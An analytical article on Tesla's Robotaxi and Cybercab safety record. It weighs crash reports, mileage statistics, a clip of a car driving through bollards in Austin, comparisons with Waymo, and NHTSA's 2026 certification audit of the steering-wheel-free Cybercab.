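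Tesla's target is much stricter than any of the human benchmarks. Someone on the call asked which milestones, such as miles per incident, would let the fleet expand faster. According to Dolphin Research's notes, management answered that reliability was essentially the only limit and would ultimately have to reach 99.99999%. The notes give no unit for this figure. If the unit is a mile, the target is one failure in 10 million miles, and Tesla would need about 30 million miles without a failure to demonstrate it, roughly 80 times as many as it had.

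### Waymo's 220 million miles

Waymo had driven 220 million miles without a human at the wheel by March 2026. Electrek points out that Tesla's 380,000 miles are less than 0.2% of that, and argues that a clean record over so few miles doesn't prove that the cars are safe.

Waymo also makes a more specific claim, that its cars have been in 94% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers can dispute them because Waymo specifies what it counts and what it compares against. They can't dispute Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in the same way until Tesla explains which incidents it left out.

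A company that has driven as many miles as Waymo can admit to many crashes and still make a good case. At the benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, human drivers would have had about 960 over the same distance. A real difference from human drivers would be easy to see in numbers that large, whereas Tesla's comparison depends on whether it had no collisions or one or two.

### The record through September

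In Motorhead, Munchen counts 24 driverless Robotaxi crash reports through the end of September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by then. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors aboard, bringing the total since July 2025 to 43. Tesla has since reported more crashes, and Loynds put the number involving Cybercabs alone at eight by mid-November.

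The crash count is consistent with other sources. The six crashes in the table above account for all of Munchen's May and June entries. Munchen's monthly figures imply 37 Robotaxi crashes through August, including those with and without monitors. In October, Lambert counted 36 reports, which probably did not yet include the September crashes.

The mileage is harder to confirm. Tesla's total had to grow about fivefold in ten weeks, from 380,000 miles on 22 July to nearly 2 million on 30 September, which takes growth of roughly 18% a week. In July, management had spoken of more than 10% a week, and exactly 10% would have brought the total to only about 1 million. The 2 million figure is believable because Tesla put many more unsupervised cars on the road in August. If the total were only 1 million, the 24 crashes would work out at one every 42,000 miles instead of one every 83,000.

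Munchen argues that Robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage. August does look worse than July, since reports tripled and mileage probably didn't. Over the longer period, though, Munchen's own totals show fewer crashes per mile after the July call than before it. Tesla had between six and nine driverless crashes before the call, depending on when in July that month's three happened, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. From the call to the end of September, it had 15 to 18 in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 89,000 to 107,000. With so few crashes, the improvement could be luck, but there is no sign of a lasting deterioration.

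Tesla's raw crash rate is also close to Waymo's. Electrek calculated in late 2025 that Waymo had one reported crash for every 98,600 driverless miles. With only 24 crashes, Tesla's underlying rate could be anywhere from about one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000, so the difference between the two companies' figures could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the services are equally safe, because the reports mix trivial contacts with serious crashes and cover different cities and years.

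### Who hit whom, and how hard

Tesla's defenders have a good case about who was at fault. Human drivers caused both crashes in the mid-June to mid-July filing, as Alvarez stressed. The first 17 reports, all from cars with monitors, include one of a city bus clipping a Tesla's mirror and one of a motor scooter running into a parked Tesla. Even Electrek, usually a harsh critic, wrote in July that Tesla's unredacted narratives had "largely vindicated Tesla on the fault question". In most of the crashes, inattentive human drivers rear-ended or sideswiped the Teslas, a pattern Waymo also reports.

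A month without causing a crash is still weak evidence of safety. The fleet drove only part of its 380,000 miles in that month, so the 3/n limit is looser than for the whole record. Tesla's cars had also caused some of the earlier crashes. In October 2025, according to Electrek, one clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and in January another hit a curb while reversing into a parking space.

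The narratives already discussed limit how many of the 24 driverless crashes Tesla could have caused. In at least five, the Tesla was moving and ran into or over something: the stump, the chain, the parked SUV in Dallas, the Austin dumpster and the Dallas pothole. Remote operators were involved in the stump, SUV and dumpster crashes. In at least four others, another vehicle hit the Tesla. Tesla's cars or operators therefore caused between 5 and 20 of the 24 crashes, or one every 100,000 to 400,000 miles. Gioino's benchmark of 229,000 miles falls inside that range, so whether Tesla did better or worse than it depends on how the other 15 crashes happened. Even the most favourable figure falls short of the 500,000-mile benchmark.

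Both comparisons favor Tesla because they exclude crashes that weren't its fault but count such crashes in the human benchmarks. The human averages include, for example, drivers who were rear-ended at a red light. If half of all minor collisions were the other driver's fault, the 229,000-mile benchmark would become 458,000 miles for collisions a driver caused. The chance of a human matching Tesla's 380,000 clean miles would then rise from 19% to about 44%.

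Legal fault also may not fully explain a crash. In the monitored crash with the worst injury, a Tesla was creeping forward at 2 mph in a right-turn lane when an SUV hit it from behind, and the monitor later sought medical evaluation. The SUV's driver was technically at fault, but Electrek asks whether overly cautious driving makes the cars more likely to get hit, which can't be determined by counting who hit whom.

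Severity is just as hard to judge from a count. The 0.40 mph contact in Dallas counts the same as a crash after which the Tesla needed a tow truck. The injury labels can mislead as well. Munchen lists a September crash that "required hospitalization", but this is almost certainly the Dallas pothole case in The Machine Record, and that case rests only on a rider's claim. Labels can also understate injuries. Gioino noted that Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision with an SUV as property damage only and later changed the entry to show that somebody had gone to hospital.

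Tesla had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with monitors aboard, or one every 57,000 miles. Gioino concluded that Robotaxis crashed four times as often as humans by Tesla's measure and eight times as often by NHTSA's. The second ratio compares all of Tesla's reported crashes, including minor bumps, with only police-reported crashes by humans, so it makes Tesla look worse than a like-for-like comparison would. The monitors made Tesla look better because they could stop the car, but Tesla doesn't publish how many crashes they prevented.

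NHTSA treats the reports more cautiously than either side. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports are meant to give the agency timely notice of crashes so that it can respond to those that raise safety concerns. Espeland (2026) presented the agency's analysis of 1,493 crashes from all companies between July 2021 and June 2025. He called the results descriptive statistics and made no safety claims.

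### Whether the bollard clip contradicts the claim

Tesla and its executives do not appear to have responded publicly to the clip or said whether they consider driving through a row of posts a notable incident.

The clip appeared 26 days after the earnings call. If the ride took place in August, it can't contradict a statement about the miles driven up to 22 July. Electrek's headline fairly contrasts the crash with the "impeccable" claim but doesn't refute it. Only the date of the post is known, so the ride could also have taken place before the call. In that case, whether it contradicts the claim would depend on the missing definition. A slow push through plastic posts isn't a "major accident", but few people would call a record impeccable if it included such a crash.

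One more minor crash barely changes the statistics. If mileage grew at the pace that Munchen's total implies, the fleet had covered about 700,000 miles by 17 August. With one event in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 4.7 per 700,000 miles, or one every 148,000 miles. That is slightly lower than the limit for 380,000 miles with no events.

This calculation favors Tesla because it assumes that the filmed crash was the only one of its kind. The public knows about that crash because a regular rider was filming from the front seat. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often an empty car, or one with a less attentive passenger, has brushed past a post and driven on. The stump and chain incidents are stronger evidence against Elluswamy's claim, since Tesla had reported both to NHTSA before he spoke.

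## What the crash implied for the Cybercab

The clip appeared 17 days before Tesla opened its Cybercab service in Austin, so reporters treated the bollard crash partly as a preview. If a Model Y could get stuck at a corner that had been closed for years, a Cybercab could too, and nobody inside would be able to drive it.

There is fairly good reason to think the Cybercab could repeat the mistake. Its lack of a steering wheel and pedals would have made almost no difference in the seconds before the Model Y hit the posts, but it matters much more if a car stays stuck.

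### How reporters connected the two

In July 2026, Tesla teased Cybercab rides for employees at its Texas factory. In *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*, Popa (2026) considered a rule change two days earlier more important because it cleared the way for a car without a steering wheel. Carscoops reported that by the time of the clip, Tesla had finished a trial with employees on private roads and was preparing to offer the car to the public. Electrek gave the end of August as the target. TechRadar and Potter expected employees to be the first to ride on Austin's public roads.

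Electrek wrote that the Cybercab would be "running the same software", and that the worrying part of the clip was the car's decision to drive through an obstacle it had already stopped for. If that is right, any car with the software could make the same decision.

TechRadar and Potter focused more on trust. TechRadar concluded that Tesla had "plenty of work to do" to support its safety claim and make people comfortable in a car without physical controls. Potter thought the gap between Tesla's marketing and the footage should matter to riders and city planners. Carscoops was the harshest. It predicted that Tesla would use the public as "test dummies", but left open whether the Cybercab would drive better than the Model Y.

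Texas took control over self-driving cars away from its cities in 2017, so the Cybercab changed nothing for Austin's planners. Potter also wrote that Tesla would expand the Cybercab service under statewide rules "instead of city-specific Robotaxi ordinances", which could give the impression that Austin was about to lose that control.

A single clip can make people doubt a safety claim. But Electrek is making a prediction about the Cybercab's software, and the clip alone isn't enough evidence for it.

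### Whether the fault would carry over

Some of that support comes from Tesla's statement in June that its taxis and its customers' cars share one driving model. The company would have little reason to train a separate one for the Cybercab.

Even the same software could behave differently in the Cybercab. Carscoops reported that the car has more memory and an upgraded version of AI4, Tesla's onboard driving computer. Tesla could use the extra memory to run a larger network. The body is also different, and if the cameras sit at different heights or angles, the network receives slightly different images of the same corner. Tesla could also have updated the software between the filmed ride and the launch.

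The chance of a similar crash in a Cybercab depends on what went wrong in the Model Y. If the network had learned that flexible posts are safe to push through, a Cybercab with the same network would probably push through them too. If the Model Y misjudged the gap between two posts, whether a Cybercab would hit them depends on its width and how accurately the software accounts for it. If a remote operator sent the car forward, the collision was partly a staff mistake, which could happen again because the Cybercab also relies on remote staff.

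The wrong turn seems to be the part of the crash most likely to recur with the Cybercab. It doesn't depend much on the size of the car, and a remote operator probably had nothing to do with it. Tesla could have corrected its map of that corner after seeing the clip, but that wouldn't prevent the same mistake at similar corners.

Tesla could easily check this by sending a Cybercab around the same corner several times, then around other corners with similar layouts. It has not published any such test.

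The Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel is a weaker part of the argument. The Model Y hit the posts even though it had a wheel and pedals, because nobody was using them. A safety monitor with a kill switch might have prevented the collision, but Tesla had removed the monitors from its Model Ys before the Cybercab arrived.

### A stuck car without controls

If a Cybercab had made the same turn and stopped at the same posts, its passengers would have had no steering wheel to grab. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes manual controls as something passengers could use to take over in an emergency. That would have been difficult even in the Model Y. The rider filming from the front passenger seat could perhaps have grabbed the wheel, but not comfortably reached the brake pedal, and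 suddenly pulling on the wheel could make things worse.

For those few seconds, a Cybercab rider would have been in nearly the same position as the rider in the clip. Both could have asked Tesla for help, but neither could realistically have driven the car. If the car stayed where it was afterward, a Cybercab rider could only wait or get out, while a Model Y rider who can drive could in principle move to the driver's seat, although Tesla might not let the controls respond to a customer.

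The broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described two bad experiences with the service in a newspaper column. Potter summarized the column in November in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. The first Cybercab stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there while its onboard assistant announced that the car was moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel the ride and request another car.

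That may have been the quickest way to get Clarkson a ride, but it didn't move the first car. A car stopped around the corner from a pickup point may be only a nuisance, but somebody would need to move one stopped inside the triangle in Austin or halfway into a traffic lane.

Clarkson's second Cybercab reportedly ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there and kept going when it reached the destination, and Clarkson could not get it to stop. This is one rider's account, and only Tesla has the data to check it, but it describes a more serious problem than the bollard clip does. Riders can usually get out of a stationary car, but in a moving one they depend on whatever stop command Tesla provides.

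The missing controls make a bigger difference to the police. An officer who finds an ordinary car blocking an intersection can tell the driver to back up, or get in and move it. An officer might also be able to move an empty Model Y if Tesla released the controls. Tesla implied this when it told Senator Markey that remote driving avoids the need to wait for a first responder. A Cybercab has no controls for an officer to steer or brake with, so the officer would have to reach Tesla, direct traffic around the car or call a tow truck.

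A recovery crew would have more options, but the lack of a steering wheel would make its work harder. Crews often need to release a car's brakes and straighten its front wheels before pulling it onto a truck. With a Cybercab, they would need Tesla to do this remotely, or they would have to lift the car or put dollies under its wheels. At a corner with flexible posts on one side and traffic on the other, this could block a lane for some time.

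Tesla may have a portable controller that technicians can plug into a Cybercab. NHTSA describes the car as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", which would also be true of a car with a plug-in controller. Tesla also builds test Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals, so it has at least designed a way to connect them. But a police officer couldn't use a controller kept in a Tesla depot until somebody brought it to the scene.

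Until that person arrives, a remote operator is the only human who can steer the car. Tesla calls remote driving a last resort, but it may be the only way short of towing to move a Cybercab that the ADS can't free. Its usefulness depends on the data link, what the operator can see and how many other cars need help at the same time. A power cut that disabled traffic lights across a neighbourhood, for example, could lead many cars to request help at once.

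Tesla doesn't disclose how many cars each remote worker covers, as The Next Web pointed out, and that number therefore matters more for the Cybercab than for the Model Y. The five crashes in which operators were driving or probably driving also matter more for the Cybercab, because they happened during this kind of low-speed recovery.

This dependence could also make operators more willing to drive a Cybercab through flexible posts, since the car may otherwise be stuck in an intersection for a long time waiting for a tow truck.

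### The launch on 3 September

Tesla began the public service on Thursday, 3 September 2026, a few days after its August target. *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026) reported that dozens of the cars went onto Austin's streets, while NHTSA referred to "a small number". Texas listed 67 Cybercabs by 22 September, so both descriptions are reasonable.

The service covered limited areas of the city. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Elluswamy called the service open to the entire public, but that Tesla had not said when it would start charging fares. NHTSA's term "commercial deployment" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first passengers paid. If employees did ride on public roads first, that stage must have been short, since TechRadar and Potter still described it as a plan in the second half of August.

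According to Loynds, Tesla at first ended Cybercab service at 11 p.m. each night. Loynds found the restriction understandable because the car has no lidar and visibility is worse at night. That explanation is plausible, but a new service might also close at night because fewer staff are working. Tesla later began offering rides around the clock in all its cities.

There is no sign that the bollard clip affected the launch. Investors reacted mainly to other news. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on the day of the launch and fell nearly 6% the next day, when NHTSA's audit became public. The polling in Condon's article cannot measure the damage to consumer confidence that TechRadar discussed, because the Pew Research Center conducted it in February, six months before the clip. In that poll, seven in ten US adults said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car.

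### How Tesla certified the car

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes and mirrors and for protection in a crash. They can then start selling or operating the vehicles, and NHTSA can ask for the evidence afterwards. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it carries passengers, as Stanciuc explains.

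Carmakers routinely self-certify cars with a steering wheel and a brake pedal. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, and the federal standards generally require all three. A company in this position usually asks NHTSA for an exemption, which covers only a small number of vehicles a year. Stanciuc found no public sign that Tesla had obtained one.

Tesla instead told NHTSA that the Cybercab complied with all "applicable" standards. The dispute is likely to depend on what "applicable" means. A standard that specifies how a driver's brake pedal must work could require every car to have a brake pedal, or it could apply only to cars with a pedal or a human driver to press it. The Cybercab would not comply under the stricter reading, but under the looser one it could comply without an exemption, and Tesla could build as many as it liked.

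The Department of Transportation's proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for automated vehicles is an argument against Tesla, because it suggests that the requirement currently applies to them. This isn't conclusive, though, since agencies also rewrite rules just to clarify them. But the change was not final when the Cybercab launched, and NHTSA said the next day that "existing standards remain in force" until it completes the process, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Popa's July article had made the regulatory path look clearer than it was.

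NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, on the day of the launch. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit is meant to examine "the process and technical data" that Tesla relied on. The agency will consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply. Press reports on 4 and 5 September said the audit started a day after the launch, probably because NHTSA announced it then.

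The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, far more than Tesla had registered in Texas. The number presumably includes cars Tesla had built but not yet put into service.

An audit isn't a finding that Tesla broke the rules, but Condon wrote that regulators investigate only certifications they believe might violate federal rules. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went through a similar investigation after it certified its own car, which has no steering wheel, and regulators eventually approved the vehicle after a formal review. Tesla may be hoping for the same result. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors in July that the company had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator and had been open about the Cybercab for years, Axios reported.

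If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, the problem will be harder to fix than a software fault. Tesla can send new driving software to the whole fleet, but it can't add a brake pedal that way. The company would need a change in the rules, an exemption or different hardware.

The audit is not about the bollard crash. NHTSA's summary does not mention the clip, and lists "public information" as what prompted the audit. The rest of the summary covers the launch, the missing controls and Tesla's certification. Whether the car violates a standard, for example by having no mirrors, is a separate question from whether its software turns into closed corners.

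Another NHTSA investigation of Tesla is more relevant to the clip. According to Condon, the agency is examining why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes as promptly as the rules require. That makes it a little harder to assume that Tesla would have reported a scuffed bumper on time. Of two other investigations, one concerns how Tesla's software performed in fog and glare, and the other concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

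### Cybercab crashes so far

By mid-November 2026, NHTSA's public data contained eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin and happened at 5 mph or less, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an Electrek article. The other four involved test cars with a human driver supervising.

The table combines these details with those from Loynds. The four low-speed crashes that Loynds describes appear to be the driverless ones.

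| Crash | Driver | Speed | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit a pothole, Austin | None | 5 mph | No injury |
| Crossed a sidewalk and went down the curb, Austin | None | 3 mph | No injury |
| Another car hit it in a parking lot, Austin | None | 5 mph or less | No injury |
| Another vehicle rear-ended it in traffic, Austin | None | 5 mph or less | No injury |
| Austin, circumstances withheld | Test driver | 5 mph | Minor injury, with hospital treatment |
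| Hit an SUV, Lehi, Utah | Test driver | 11 mph | Nobody hospitalized |
| Hit a car on a highway, Philadelphia | Test driver | 53 mph | Unknown |
| Tampa, circumstances withheld | Test driver | Not given | Property damage |

Loynds doesn't specify whether the Austin injury happened in a driverless car. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of the same data, states that nobody was hurt in the four driverless crashes. The Turkish site Webtekno, in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, counts two injury crashes and says both happened during supervised testing. It calls those tests high-speed, which doesn't fit a crash at 5 mph, but its account otherwise agrees with AutoPro's.

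None of the driverless crashes closely matches the bollard event. The most similar is the one in which a car crossed a sidewalk, because that car also drove slowly through a space not meant for cars. It may have misread the edge of the road much as the Model Y misread the corner. But Loynds doesn't mention it stopping in front of an obstacle and then pushing through, as the Model Y did in the strangest part of the clip. The crashes involving poles and dumpsters in the same article happened in the wider Robotaxi fleet.

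The supervised crashes are harder to compare, partly because Tesla withheld all four narratives as confidential business information, according to AutoPro. A human driver was also responsible for the car each time, so even a collision with a row of posts would be weaker evidence about the driverless service.

Electrek took the eight crashes as a sign that speed is the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving program, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the eight is known to have happened at highway speed, and two of the supervised crashes happened at 11 mph or less. The bollard crash suggests a different limitation, since the Model Y was barely moving and had several seconds to choose a better action.

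A Cybercab also lost the outer panel of its left door in a crash in Philadelphia in early October. In *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, Lambert (2026) could not establish who was at fault or whether the software was driving. Tesla had no permit to operate automated vehicles in Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia crash is probably a ninth crash, because AutoPro dates all four supervised crashes in the file to September.

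Lambert adds that the Cybercab's body panels are unpainted plastic with the colour mixed in. A light scrape against a flexible post might therefore mark them less than it would a painted Model Y. Tesla has to report such contact only if it causes damage.

The eight crashes in the data released on 16 November probably happened in little more than the first month of service, not the two months that several headlines reported, because crash reports take a while to become public. If all four driverless crashes happened in September, Cybercabs accounted for four of the six driverless Robotaxi crashes that Munchen counts for that month, though they made up only 67 of the 476 Teslas on the Texas list at the time. That is a poor start, but other vehicles hit the Cybercab in two of the four crashes, and Tesla may have used the new cars more heavily than the rest of the fleet.

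This record includes no bollard crash, but that is weak evidence that Tesla fixed the problem. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the fleet's unsupervised total at one million miles around the launch, and Munchen's total was nearly two million by the end of September. If Cybercabs drove about 14% of the difference, in line with their share of the Texas list, they covered roughly 140,000 miles. The Model Ys had one known bollard crash in about 700,000 miles. At that rate, Cybercabs with the same fault would still have had an 82% chance of finishing September without a bollard crash.
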